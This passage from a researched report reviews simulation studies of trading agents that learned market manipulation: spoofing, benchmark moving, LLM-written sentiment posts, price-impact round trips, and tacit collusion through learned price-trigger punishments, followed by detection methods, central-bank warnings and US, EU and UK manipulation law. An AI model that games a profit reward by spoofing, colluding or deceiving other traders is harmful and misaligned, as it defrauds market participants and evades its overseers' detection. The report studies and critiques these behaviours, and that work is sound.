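He then replaced it with a Q-learning agent. The agent saw only a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it owned shares, whether it had open orders, and whether a sale would reach its profit target. It could buy immediately, post a bid slightly below the market, refresh that bid, sell everything, cancel its orders or do nothing. Its reward was the dollar profit on each completed position minus a small fee for every message to the exchange, with no term for spoofing.

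After ten simulated days of training, the agent was spoofing. Its average daily profit was $23,644 with bids of 750 shares, $120,997 with 1,500 and $61,764 with 2,500. A version that could neither post bids below the market nor cancel orders never spoofed, and earned $405.

When the bids were for 2,500 shares, the ten imbalance traders together lost about $7 million a day. Nine of them lost an average of $756,587 each, and the one closest to the exchange lost $214,718. The agent collected less than 1 percent of the total. The rest went to the thousand ordinary traders, which Byrd attributes to the imbalance traders no longer being able to exploit them. A manipulator's profit can therefore be a poor measure of how much it disrupts a market.

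While spoofing, the agent also suffered rare but very large losses, which Byrd thinks occurred when its false bids executed by accident.

In *From Single to Multi-Agent AI Traders*, Warlick (2024), a student of Byrd's, repeated the experiment with a neural network in place of the table of Q values. This agent also learned to spoof, but it often learned to make money honestly instead. A profit reward therefore doesn't always produce spoofing, even in a market where spoofing pays well.

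### Training the agent not to spoof

Byrd could not simply forbid spoofing, because each of the agent's orders was legitimate on its own, so he trained a neural network to recognize the pattern from 20 consecutive actions by the same trader. The network outputs a score, Θ, between 0 for ordinary trading and 1 for spoofing. Its data consisted of about 2.6 million sequences from the simulated days with the handwritten spoofer, of which 3.2 percent were spoofing. Its only inputs were whether each action was a buy or a sell and whether the trader was placing or cancelling an order.

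On held-out data, the recognizer missed one of about 17,000 spoofing sequences and wrongly flagged 36 of about 505,000 others. But the test was easy, because all the spoofing examples came from one program. A similar recognizer did almost as well when given only whether each action placed or cancelled an order, which suggests that the simulated honest traders cancelled orders very differently from the spoofer. Real market makers cancel most of their orders, so cancellations would be a much weaker clue on an exchange.

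Byrd then used the recognizer to change the agent's reward, a technique called reward shaping. Whenever the agent closed a profitable position, it received

r′ = r × (1 − Θ)

where r is the original profit. A $1,000 profit counts as $950 if Θ is 0.05 and as $100 if Θ is 0.9. He also tried a second method, action reranking, which leaves the reward alone. Before each move, the recognizer scores what the agent's recent history would look like after every possible action, and the agent becomes less likely to choose the suspicious ones.

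| Trader in Byrd's market | Average daily profit | Average Θ |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten honest rules | $517 | 0.000 |
| RL, no bids below the market or cancellations | $405 | 0.000 |
| Handwritten spoofing rules | $48,627 | 0.842 |
| RL, all actions | $61,764 | 0.755 |
| RL, all actions, shaped reward | $19,987 | 0.072 |
| RL, all actions, reranking | $21,871 | 0.043 |

The agent earned 68 percent less with the shaped reward and 65 percent less with reranking than it did when spoofing with 2,500-share bids. Compared with its most profitable setting, which earned $120,997, the reduction is more than 80 percent. Both methods also eliminated the rare, very large losses.

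Byrd concludes that the guided agents made respectable profits without learning to spoof, but his figures leave room for doubt. The guided agents earned about forty times as much as the honest ones, and the ten imbalance traders together still lost between $760,000 and $790,000 a day, compared with about $14,000 when the RL agent was unable to spoof. Patient, honest bids may have happened to mislead the imbalance traders, or the agents may have found a form of spoofing that didn't resemble the handwritten one. Byrd acknowledges that his method can only discourage behavior that the recognizer detects.

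Another weakness of the formula is that it can reduce the reward for spoofing to zero but never below, so a sufficiently profitable spoof may still be worthwhile. If a spoof earns $10,000 and Θ is 0.9, the agent receives $1,000, more than it would get from an honest trade that earned $400. A fixed penalty for high scores would fix this, but it would also penalize honest trades that the recognizer misclassified.

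### Moving a benchmark

Spoofing works only if other traders react to false orders. A benchmark manipulator only has to move the price with its own trades, and it can lose money on those trades.

Suppose an agent buys 10,000 shares at an average of 5 cents above their value, overpaying by $500. The purchases raise the closing price by 3 cents. The agent's owner also holds a contract that pays according to the closing price on 100,000 units, so the contract gains $3,000 and the scheme nets $2,500. It would break even if the closing price rose by only half a cent.

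What the agent learns depends on which profits its reward includes. If the reward counts only the share trades, it registers a loss of $500, and the agent learns to avoid such trades. If the reward counts the owner's whole portfolio, it registers a gain of $2,500, and the agent learns to repeat them. A developer could switch to the whole-portfolio reward for a good reason, such as teaching the agent to manage the firm's overall risk.

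The sizes in the example are plausible. Zhang (2019) notes that contracts that settle on a benchmark often have a much larger volume than the trades that determine it.

In 2021, Michael Barr, Gabriel Rauterberg, Megan Shearer and Michael Wellman examined whether an RL agent would discover this kind of scheme, and also made legal proposals. Their work built on a simulation from *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman, 2019), in which the researchers wrote the manipulator's strategy themselves. The later technical version, *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022), compares a simple manipulator with one trained by deep RL, which uses neural networks to choose actions. In each case, a single manipulator held contracts tied to a benchmark, and the other traders had no stake in the benchmark.

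The manipulator did worse in the market itself but gained much more through its contracts. The traders as a group also earned less surplus in the market, where surplus is the difference between what an asset is worth to a trader and its price. Total surplus rises once Shearer and Rauterberg add the manipulator's gain on the benchmark. This doesn't show that manipulation is good for everyone, because the total leaves out whoever holds the other side of the contracts. In the example above, those people lose $3,000.

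We can't infer from this experiment how much a real manipulator would earn, because the background traders in this market followed simple fixed strategies. Traders who noticed the unusual buying could sell to the manipulator and push the price back down, making the scheme more expensive. The experiment does show that an agent can learn to accept losses in one place for a larger gain elsewhere. A reviewer who looked only at the agent's trades might mistake those losses for incompetence.

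### An agent that writes social media posts

Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, gave a reinforcement-learning trader control of a language model. About every 30 seconds, the agent chose two numbers. The first set how many shares to buy or sell. The second set the opinion of the stock to express, from −1 (extremely negative) to +1 (extremely positive). Llama 3.2, a small language model from Meta, used the second number and some recent orders to write a social media post. The agent's reward was the percentage change in its portfolio's value. The agent had no information about what the second number did.

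The intended victim was a program that read a sample of posts about once a minute. Another model classified each post as positive, neutral or negative, and the program traded in the direction of the prevailing mood. Both programs traded against recorded Nasdaq orders in eight stocks and one exchange-traded fund. Most posts in the feed came from a language model that had seen only those recorded orders.

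Byrd ran 180 trials in which the agent's posts reached the victim and 180 in which the agent posted nothing. The agent's average daily profit was about $533 without the posts and $803 with them, an increase of 50 percent, and it was higher on seven of the nine securities. Byrd concludes that the agent learned to influence prices through its posts.

The victim's losses make this less convincing, because they grew by only about $2 a day, or 14 percent, while the agent gained $270. The victim's trades may have moved prices in a way that let the agent profit from the recorded orders. The gain could also be luck, since daily results varied by thousands of dollars and Byrd reports no significance test. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads, treating the trials as independent, puts the gain at about 1.4 standard errors. Researchers usually want at least two. A comparison matched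 by stock and day might give a clearer answer.

All the results with posts come from the same hours of data the agent had trained on. When Byrd tested the trader alone on later data, its average profit fell to about $20, so it had mostly learned the details of particular hours. The experiment also lacks a trial with random posts, which would show whether the agent's choice of mood mattered or whether any extra posts would have helped.

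The victim is the experiment's other weak point because it always trades on sentiment and never learns to ignore an unreliable source. Byrd suggests replacing it with a second learning agent, which could discover when the feed was misleading. Even the language-model traders in the previous section were somewhat more selective. The experiment is best read as showing that someone can connect the parts of a pump-and-dump scheme without describing the scheme to the agent, though it is still uncertain whether the agent learned to use them.

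### Manipulation through price impact alone

An agent can sometimes profit from a series of purchases and sales without false orders, false news or an outside contract. Whether it can depends on market impact, which is how the price responds to the size of each trade.

In a hypothetical market, a trade of 100 shares moves the price by 1 cent, and the effect of larger trades grows with the square root of their size. An agent buys 100 shares nine times, raising the price from $10.00 to $10.09. If each purchase executes at the new price, the agent pays an average of $10.05 a share. It then sells all 900 shares at once. The sale lowers the price by only 3 cents, because the square root of 9 is 3, and executes at $10.06. The agent earns 1 cent a share, or $9 before fees.

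If price impact were linear, the final sale would push the price down by the full 9 cents and the agent would lose $45. The profit therefore comes from non-linear impact, in which one large sale moves the price less than many small purchases of the same total size.

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, tested how easily an agent finds such a strategy. They follow the mathematical literature in calling any round trip that is expected to profit from its own impact price manipulation, whether or not it deceives anyone. In their market, each trade permanently moves the price by

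θ × |v|^δ

in the direction of the trade, where v is the quantity, θ sets the strength of the impact, and δ sets its shape. With δ = 1, impact is linear. They chose δ = 0.1, an extreme case in which a trade of 20 shares moves the price only 1.35 times as much as a trade of one share. The trader also pays a temporary cost that grows with the size of each trade, and random price movements hide the effect of its orders. It has 21 steps to trade and must finish with no shares.

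The researchers compared the agent with a more traditional trader that knows the correct formula but has to estimate its parameters from past orders. Small errors in these estimates matter because the trader then optimizes for the wrong market conditions. With 500 past orders and moderate volatility, for example, its average estimate of δ was 0.79, when the true value was 0.1. The RL agent skips the estimation and learns directly from 500 practice runs.

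| Volatility | Optimizer that knows the true values | Values estimated from 500 orders | Values estimated from 5,000 orders | RL, 500 practice runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0020 | 23 | −1,071 | 13 | 5 |
| 0.0030 | 25 | −2,562 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.0168 | 48 | −5,942 | −4,082 | 11 |

The table gives average profit in ten-thousandths of the model's currency unit. At the two lower volatilities, the RL agent made a small but statistically significant profit, while the traditional trader with the same amount of data lost heavily. The agent did better because it avoided disastrous mistakes. It earned only about a fifth as much as the optimizer that knew the true values. With ten times as much data, the traditional trader beat the agent at the lowest volatility.

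At the highest volatility, which Tsaknaki and colleagues derived from Microsoft's share price in April 2018, no method earned a statistically significant profit, even with perfect knowledge of the market. There may still be a small average gain, since a thousand tests can miss one among such large price swings. But the same swings would make it difficult for an agent to learn from its results.

The reward in this experiment also helped the agent more than it should have. As printed, it credits the agent with price times quantity for buying, although buying costs money. This gave the agent a reason to keep buying that had nothing to do with market impact, and the rule that it must end with no shares forced it to sell everything at the last step. Together, the reward and this rule already produce the outline of the winning strategy. When the researchers reversed the sign, the agent sold first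 and bought back at the end, which works equally well in this market. The tests measured actual cash, so the learned strategy did make money, but the agent may have discovered less of it than the title suggests.

*Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (Zhou, Chen and Wei, 2026) reports a related result from a different training method. The researchers repeatedly altered a trading program and kept the versions that finished with the most valuable portfolios. The program traded against 20,000 simulated retail investors who tended to buy after prices had risen. It learned to buy for about 26 days, push the price up by buying and selling simultaneously for 38 days, sell gradually for 130 days, and wait for the price to recover. Over 2,000 trading days, it repeated this about nine times and earned 37.7 percent in total on average, or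 roughly 4 percent a year.

The model explicitly allowed wash trades and let them raise the price, so the program didn't have to invent them. It didn't need them either, because its return was slightly higher when the researchers removed the wash trades' effect on the price. In a simplified mathematical version of the market, the repeating cycle disappeared when price impact became linear. Some profit could remain even then, since Zhou and colleagues also found profitable strategies in conditions that could not sustain a cycle.

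Tsaknaki and colleagues cite studies finding that non-linear impact is common for individual trades. Their model makes the stronger assumption that a trade's entire effect on the price is permanent. If much of that effect faded before the agent sold, the strategy would earn less or lose money. They leave that case to future research. Spoofing and benchmark manipulation don't depend on the shape of the impact curve, so linear impact would not prevent an agent from learning them.

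### What would carry over to live markets

One objection to these experiments is that researchers gave the agents the actions that manipulation requires. Tsaknaki and colleagues make this criticism of an early study, *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015), in which the agent learned when to use manipulative actions that the researchers had already defined. The criticism applies less to Byrd's spoofing agent, which used ordinary actions, although Byrd had checked beforehand that they could be combined into a profitable spoof. A market maker has to post and cancel orders, so a firm could not prevent spoofing by removing those abilities.

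*Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2023) models a market maker that earns money by quoting prices and is penalized for holding too much stock. The market maker has no spoofing action. The paper derives the conditions under which its best strategy would include a large order on one side of the book followed by an order on the other. The result applies to any algorithm that finds the best strategy in the model, regardless of how it was trained. *TradeGauntlet* (2026), a test of trading controls that includes language-model traders, groups this paper with Byrd's work as research on adaptive manipulators.

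Cartea and colleagues checked the conditions against Nasdaq data, which partly answers the objection that the markets are simulated. In April 2023, market orders to buy Apple shares arrived almost nine times as often when the order book was tilted toward buyers as when it was tilted toward sellers. The orders were smaller when the book was tilted toward buyers, but their total quantity was still nearly four times as large. A market maker that wants to sell would therefore benefit from making the book look full of buyers. For every stock they examined, an algorithm would learn to spoof if its tolerance for holding stock fell within a certain range. The range shrinks as the spread narrows, and spoofing stops being worthwhile if the spread is zero.

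The data show how traders respond to the order book under normal conditions, when most large orders are genuine, and they might respond less if false orders became common. Cartea and colleagues also count some large orders that the market maker is willing to have executed because it expects to resell the shares quickly. Those orders mislead other traders, but they are not spoofing, which requires an intent to cancel.

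The simplicity of the victims is a more serious problem for the profit figures. Byrd's imbalance traders kept trading while losing $750,000 a day to a pattern in the order book, whereas a real firm would investigate or switch its program off. Real firms do have good reason to keep using imbalance, so live agents would probably still find opportunities, but smaller and shorter-lived ones than Byrd's did.

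Whether an agent learns to manipulate prices may depend more on how it is trained than on how clever it is. An agent that practices on a fixed recording of past orders can't learn that spoofing works, because its false bids can't make anyone else raise a quote. It can learn this in a simulator where other traders respond, from a model that predicts how prices react to large orders, or by continuing to learn in the live market. Live learning is expensive and noisy. *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025) finds that when many AI traders learn at once, they all learn less well because their experiments distort the price signals they learn from. However, a high-frequency firm collects far more experience in a day than any agent in that study had.

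A responsive simulator can also help a firm catch this problem before an agent goes live. The firm could run the agent twice in the same simulated market, once normally and once with the orders it later cancels hidden from the other traders. If most of the profit disappears in the second run, that profit probably comes from the impression those orders create. This test would not detect benchmark manipulation, in which every order may execute.

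Benchmark manipulation may also be the easiest of these schemes to learn in a real market, because it doesn't require a gullible victim or an unusual impact curve, and large positions that depend on a benchmark are common. If a firm trained an agent on the profit of the firm's whole portfolio and let it trade the shares that set the benchmark, the agent would have the means and the incentive to manipulate it.

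## How several agents can move prices together without an agreement

If two hedge funds agree to place smaller orders so that both get better prices, they are running a cartel. Their trading agents can learn to do the same without exchanging a message, because each learns from its own profits that smaller orders earn more. Some agents can also learn to push a price too high together and then sell to traders who bought because it was rising.

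Most of the evidence comes from two simulation studies by the same three economists. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tested whether reinforcement learning (RL) agents given an asset's value would compete away the profit from that information. The agents learned to compete less than they could have, and earned more as a result.

### Why holding back pays

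When informed traders buy, they raise the price toward the value they know, which reduces their profit on each share. In a hypothetical market, a share trades at $10.00, two traders know it is worth $11.20, and every 100 shares they buy raise the price by 10 cents. Both pay the final price.

| Trader A buys | Trader B buys | Final price | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | $10.80 | $160 | $160 |
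| 300 | 300 | $10.60 | $180 | $180 |
| 450 | 300 | $10.75 | $202.50 | $135 |

When both buy 400 shares, neither can earn more by changing its order alone, so this is the competitive outcome. Both would earn more by buying 300, as a cartel would, but then each would be tempted to buy 450 at the other's expense. In general, the two order sizes are

competitive order = (v − v̄) / ((I + 1) × λ)

cartel order = (v − v̄) / (2 × I × λ)

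Here v is the asset's true value, v̄ is its usual value, I is the number of informed traders, and λ is the price rise per share bought.

The simulated market repeats this situation with a new asset in each period. It has two agents, a noise trader who places random orders, and a group of investors who ignore short-term news. These investors buy when the price is below its usual level and sell when it is above. A market maker sees the combined orders of the agents and the noise trader and sets a single price, weighing accuracy against the cost of holding stock. The asset's value then becomes known, and each agent makes a profit or a loss.

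The agents used Q-learning, the method described in the previous section. Each chose among 15 order sizes and had three pieces of information: the current asset's value, the previous asset's value and the previous price. Dou and colleagues scored the outcome as

Δ = (agents' profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

so that 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel.

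### A punishment learned from prices

With little noise trading, Δ averaged about 0.75, and the agents earned about 10 percent more than they would have by competing. These figures are consistent because, in the example above, even a perfect cartel of two gains only 12.5 percent. In that example, a Δ of 0.75 corresponds to each trader buying 350 shares and earning $175.

The agents began by trying random orders, and large ones seemed most profitable. Profits shrank once both agents were placing large orders. Occasional experiments then showed that smaller orders earned more in one situation, when the previous price had reacted only moderately to the previous asset's value. If both agents placed small orders, the next price also reacted moderately, so the situation kept recurring. After a strong price reaction, large orders still earned the most, and both agents went back to them.

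When one agent buys too much, it moves the price, and both agents then compete hard for a while. The competition works as a punishment, although each agent has only a table of numbers. Economists call this kind of response a price-trigger strategy.

Dou and colleagues tested this explanation on the trained agents in three ways. First, they added an unexpected outside order and observed the agents in the next period. An order equal to 0.25 percent of an agent's usual size had no effect, but orders of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 percent all set off aggressive trading of about the same strength, as a threshold rule would. Second, they forced one agent to trade too much for a single period. It gained at the other's expense, and both then earned less than usual in the next period. Third, they removed the previous price from the agents' information, and Δ fell to zero. This last test is the most convincing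 because it shows that the extra profit depended on watching the price.

### A shared learning bias

When there is a lot of noise trading, an agent can infer little from the price about what the other agent did, and the punishment disappears. The agents still earned more than competitors would have, because of a bias in how they learn. If an agent buys heavily just as the noise trader also buys, it overpays and takes a large loss. It then lowers its estimate of how profitable large orders are and stops placing them, so it never finds out that the loss was bad luck. A lucky profit distorts the estimate for less time, because the agent keeps placing the order and later results correct the average. Since large orders are the most exposed to noise, both agents drift toward small ones.

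In the learning-bias case, when the researchers forced one agent to trade more, it earned more, but the other agent didn't respond and the first returned to its small orders. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity" and the price-trigger version "artificial intelligence". When few investors ignored the news, the agents showed only the learning bias, even with low noise.

The two versions also give the agents' owners different incentives. A firm whose agent has the learning bias could raise its profits by training the agent better, so it has a reason to fix the bias. With a price trigger, the agent already does roughly as well as it can against its rival, so its owner would gain little by changing it.

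Both versions made the market worse for everyone else. Prices were further from the asset's value and less informative, and liquidity, the market's ability to absorb orders, was lower. The study measures informativeness as the variance of the informed traders' orders divided by the variance of the noise trader's orders. If the traders in the example always cut their orders from 400 to 350 shares, that ratio would fall by about 23 percent. The price would also stop at $10.70 instead of $10.80, further from the true value of $11.20. According to a March 2025 draft by Dou and colleagues, when the agents use price triggers, they profit mainly at the expense of investors who ignore the news, and when they have the learning bias, they profit mainly at the expense of noise traders.

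Collusion is weakest at moderate noise in both accounts of the results, but they differ on whether it disappears there. In the 2025 paper, which is more detailed, profits are above the competitive level at every noise level tested and lowest in the middle of the range. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, says that collusion appears when noise is low or high, "but not in the middle".

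### Planning agents and trend followers

The follow-up study, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), gives the agents a planning module that estimates how an order placed now will change the market later. The market also contains investors who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs who trade against mispricing but have too little capital to correct it fully.

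Suppose good news raises a share's value from $10 to $11. The agents all buy heavily at the same time and push the price past $11. Trend followers see the rise and buy too, pushing the price to $12. The agents sell to them during this rise, and the price then falls back to $11, leaving the late buyers with a loss. The same scheme works in reverse after bad news. The simulated agents learned this pattern when trend following was strong.

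Such a scheme is harder to sustain than simple restraint. Once the price is far too high, each agent has a reason to sell before the others do. If one agent fails to buy at the start, no bubble forms, so the others have little to withhold as punishment. Dou reports that the agents overcame both problems with a compound set of price triggers, without communicating or being programmed to cooperate. According to Goldstein, agents using ordinary Q-learning did not produce this pattern.

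The planning agents' strategy is much closer to manipulation than holding back is. The colluding agents in the earlier study trade toward the asset's true value, only too little, and can profit without drawing anyone else into the market. The planning agents push the price beyond what they know the asset is worth, and profit from people who mistake the rise for news. Zhou and colleagues' program, covered in the previous section, exploited trend-chasing investors in a similar way, but it acted alone. When several agents share the trading, each one's orders may look less suspicious. An investigator would see informed traders who bought on good news and later took their profits.

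In 2026, Goldstein described both studies as works in progress. The planning result in particular needs testing in other simulated markets. It depends on trend followers who keep buying and arbitrageurs who can't stop the bubble. Both exist in real markets, but their strength varies widely.

### Would it happen in a real market?

The agents in the 2025 paper learned slowly. Training took between 20 million and 50 billion periods, including a final million in which no agent changed its strategy. At one decision a second during US trading hours, training would take between three and 8,500 years. At a thousand decisions a second, it would take between one day and eight years, but market conditions would have to stay the same throughout.

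Dou and colleagues reply that firms train their agents in simulators. That solves the problem of time, but the agents in the experiment learned together, each adjusting to the other. Two firms that trained their agents separately might produce agents that hold back at different prices or fail to recognize each other's restraint. The simulated agents also learned the previous asset's exact value after every period, which let them judge whether the price had moved too much. Traders in ordinary shares rarely get such clear feedback.

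Both agents also ran the same algorithm with the same settings. The March 2025 draft says this similarity helps collusion but isn't necessary for it, and that firms may end up with similar agents by building on the same models. When the researchers let agents choose how carefully to learn, the agents tended to settle on cruder methods, even though an agent could have gained by switching to a better one on its own. In a real firm, people would make that choice, and they would probably pick the better method.

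Collusion also weakened as the number of competing agents grew. The main experiments had two agents, and no new traders could enter the market. In the example above, if the two traders each limit themselves to 300 shares, a third who knows the share's value would also buy 300. The price would reach $10.90, and each of the original traders would earn $90 instead of $180. Collusion is therefore most plausible where only a few firms have the data or speed to compete, such as in specialized high-frequency trading.

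Goldstein is more confident that the results will carry over to real markets. He argues that people may behave differently in a laboratory, whereas an algorithm would not. But an algorithm's behavior also depends on its rivals and the data it receives, and those would change even if its code did not. Market data can't easily settle the question because, as Goldstein notes, researchers don't know which traders use which algorithms. The studies are good evidence that collusion doesn't require an agreement, but not that trading agents are colluding now.

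### Language models and herding

Traders can also move together by herding, which means copying others and ignoring their own information. Language models seem to do this less than people. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated an experiment on 32 finance professionals, replacing them with four language models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. Each trader received a private signal about an asset's value and could see earlier trades.

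The models followed their private signals in 61 to 97 percent of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46 to 51 percent for the professionals. They let the trading history override their own information in at most 9 percent of decisions, compared with about 20 percent for people. When they did, they usually traded against the trend. When Hansen and Lee added advice on maximizing profit, the models sometimes followed the crowd where that was the best choice, but they still tended not to.

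The good behavior was somewhat fragile, since the models made very few rational decisions when the researchers used red for a good signal and green for a bad one. Newer models have also replaced all four models. Still, *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports a similar result, with language-model traders in simulated markets not producing the large bubbles that human traders do.

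Despite both results, language-model agents could still all sell at once. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, covered earlier, hundreds of agents crashed a market because they had read the same false headline. They weren't copying each other, so a test for herding would have missed the problem. Hansen and Lee gave their traders separate private signals, and they explicitly leave the dangers of shared models to other research. The type of agent also matters. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) describes an experiment on investor withdrawals in which Q-learning agents tended to overreact and withdraw their money too early.

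### Which conduct existing rules could reach

Manipulation rules generally require a culpable state of mind, which later sections examine. Even leaving state of mind aside, some kinds of joint price movement are stronger candidates for manipulation than others.

| Conduct | What happens | Could manipulation rules reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Herding | Agents copy earlier trades. | Ordinarily no, because they aren't trying to mislead anyone or distort the price. |
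| Common reaction | Agents respond alike to the same information. | Ordinarily no, but the rules may reach a person who planted false information. |
| Collusion by restraint | Agents trade less than competitors would. | Doubtful, because the orders are genuine and send no false signal. |
| Coordinated bubble | Agents push the price past its value and sell to trend followers. | Possibly, if someone responsible for an agent had the required state of mind. |

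Competition law is the more natural tool against restraint, and Dou and colleagues note that the main US antitrust statute, the Sherman Act, also covers financial markets. But enforcers look for communication or shared intent, and the agents in the study had neither. Aaron Brown's main objection to the study, in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), is that collusion means a secret agreement, so it makes no sense to call the agents' behavior collusion while denying any agreement.

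Brown has a point about the word "collusion", especially for the learning bias, which involves no response to the other agent. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that some economists would not call it collusion either. But other traders get the same worse prices whatever the term, and Brown's objection doesn't account for the price-trigger result, in which agents gave up immediate profit and competed harder after a deviation.

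Goldstein would change the rules so that regulators could act without proof of communication or intent. A rule against restrained trading would be too broad, because every large investor trades cautiously to avoid moving the price. A better rule might target the way agents punish each other for abandoning restraint. Dou and colleagues exposed this punishment by forcing one agent to deviate and watching how the other responded, and a regulator could ask firms to run the same test in a simulator. The test would detect price-trigger strategies but miss restraint that results from the learning bias.

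### The Bank of England's warnings

Bank of England officials have repeatedly raised these risks. In May 2024, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors threats to the financial system, gave a speech about "deep trading agents". Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reports his warning that such agents could collude in ways that evade detection, and that heads of trading would be held responsible if anything went wrong.

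The Bank of England's April 2025 *Financial Stability in Focus* says AI models could facilitate collusion or other manipulation without their human manager intending it or knowing about it. It adds that a model might learn that it profits from market stress and act to make stress more likely. That October, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time, according to Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

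By 2026 the Bank was paying more attention to autonomous agents. In June, Breeden said in *Agents of change* (2026) that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. She warned that agents responding the same way to the same triggers could amplify volatility, and raised the possibility of market-wide limits on their trading. According to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026), Hall said in November that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the committee's assessment that month also examined how agents at different institutions might respond to similar information.

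These statements are warnings about what agents could do and add no evidence that agents have colluded in a live market. The Bank is helping to collect some experimental evidence through *Project Logos* (2026), run jointly with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank. The project places language-model portfolio managers in a simulated market. Breeden said the researchers want to learn which features of an agent's design cause herding.

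## What the law prohibits and what state of mind it requires

Most rules against market manipulation require both prohibited conduct and a particular state of mind, which US lawyers call scienter. The state of mind may be a purpose, such as misleading other traders, or recklessness, which is disregard for an obvious danger. An agent can carry out the conduct as well as a human trader can, but the law applies to people and companies, and the people behind the agent may have wanted only to make a profit.

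Suppose a firm trains an RL agent like the one in Byrd's experiment and rewards it only for profit. The agent learns to post large bids, sell at the higher price that results, and cancel the bids. Nobody at the firm wanted this or has noticed it. The table shows how the main rules would apply to the firm. The last column is an interpretation of the rules' wording, because the courts have not yet settled the question.

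| Rule | Prohibited conduct | State of mind | Does it cover the firm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Exchange Act, section 9(a)(2) | A series of transactions that creates active trading or moves the price | Purpose of inducing others to trade | No |
| US Exchange Act, section 10(b), and Rule 10b-5 | Manipulation or deception in connection with a securities trade | Intent or, in most courts, recklessness | Only if someone was reckless |
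| US anti-spoofing provision, 7 U.S.C. 6c(a)(5) | Bidding or offering with a plan to cancel before execution | Intent to cancel; recklessness is not enough | Probably not |
| CFTC Rule 180.1 | Manipulation or fraud in connection with futures, swaps or commodities | Intent or recklessness | Only if someone was reckless |
| CFTC Rule 180.2 | Causing an artificial price, or trying to | Specific intent | No |
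| EU Market Abuse Regulation, Article 12(1)(a) | Orders or trades that give, or are likely to give, false signals, or that fix an artificial price | None stated | Probably yes |
| EU criminal directive, 2014/57/EU | Similar conduct, at least in serious cases | Intent | No, unless national law goes further |
| UK Market Abuse Regulation, Article 12(1)(a) | Same as the EU regulation | None stated | Probably yes |
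| UK Financial Services Act 2012, section 90 | Creating a false impression of a market or price | Intent to create the impression, plus a further mental element | No |

### US securities law

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 contains the main US rules for shares and other securities. Section 9(a)(2), codified in *Title 15* of the U.S. Code, prohibits a series of transactions that creates "actual or apparent active trading" or moves the price, if the trader's purpose is to induce others to buy or sell. Any large purchase can raise a price, so purpose distinguishes a manipulator from an investor. Nobody at the hypothetical firm had that purpose. The agent arguably did, because its bids made money only when other traders raised their quotes, but it is a program, and the statute applies to a "person".

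Section 9(a)(1) prohibits wash trades, which involve no change of ownership and are made to create a misleading appearance of activity. If two of a firm's agents accidentally trade with each other, the trade doesn't violate the rule.

Section 10(b) is broader and prohibits "any manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance" that breaks the SEC's rules. The most important rule, Rule 10b-5, covers schemes to defraud, false statements about important facts, and practices that operate as a fraud. The Supreme Court held in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) that negligence is not enough to violate section 10(b). Lower courts generally accept recklessness as sufficient, but they define it narrowly. The CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, cites a 1977 decision that described recklessness as an extreme departure from ordinary care. Under that definition, the departure must create a danger of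 misleading buyers or sellers that the person knew about or that was so obvious he must have known.

The outcome for the hypothetical firm therefore depends on what its staff knew. If they knew that similar agents had learned to spoof in experiments, trained their own in a simulator where other traders react to its bids, and never checked its cancellations, a court might well find recklessness. If they tested the agent for spoofing and the test missed it, they were negligent at most. A firm that never considered the possibility is the hardest to judge, but its excuse should weaken as experiments like Byrd's become better known and the danger becomes more obvious.

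A violation of the Exchange Act is a crime if it is "willful". According to the law firm Rahman Ravelli, individuals then face up to 20 years in prison and fines of up to $5 million.

### US derivatives law

The CFTC enforces separate rules for futures, swaps and commodities. Congress added a ban on spoofing in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which defines it as placing a bid or offer "with the intent to cancel" it before it executes.

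The CFTC's *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013) explains how the agency interprets the ban on spoofing. A single order can be a violation, but the trader must intend to cancel it, so recklessness is not enough. The trader need not intend to mislead anyone or move the price. Industry groups had asked for such a requirement, arguing that lawful and unlawful orders would otherwise look the same, but the CFTC said the statute did not allow one.

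The CFTC also declined to give partly filled orders a blanket exemption. Such an order may still be a spoof if the trader planned to cancel all of it before execution. Canceling an order as part of a good-faith attempt to trade is lawful. A company that needs 800 contracts might order 1,000 to be safe and cancel the rest once it has enough, a practice that worried one of the industry groups. Whether this was spoofing would depend on the company's intent when it placed the order.

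The anti-spoofing provision is hard to apply to spoofing that a trading agent has learned. Nobody at the hypothetical firm intended to cancel the agent's orders, and even extreme carelessness would not meet the intent requirement. An enforcer could argue that the orders were "of the character of" spoofing, which the statute also covers, but the CFTC's guidance applies the intent requirement to the whole provision. The firm would find it much harder to deny intent if a manager saw that the agent always canceled its large bids but left it running because it made money.

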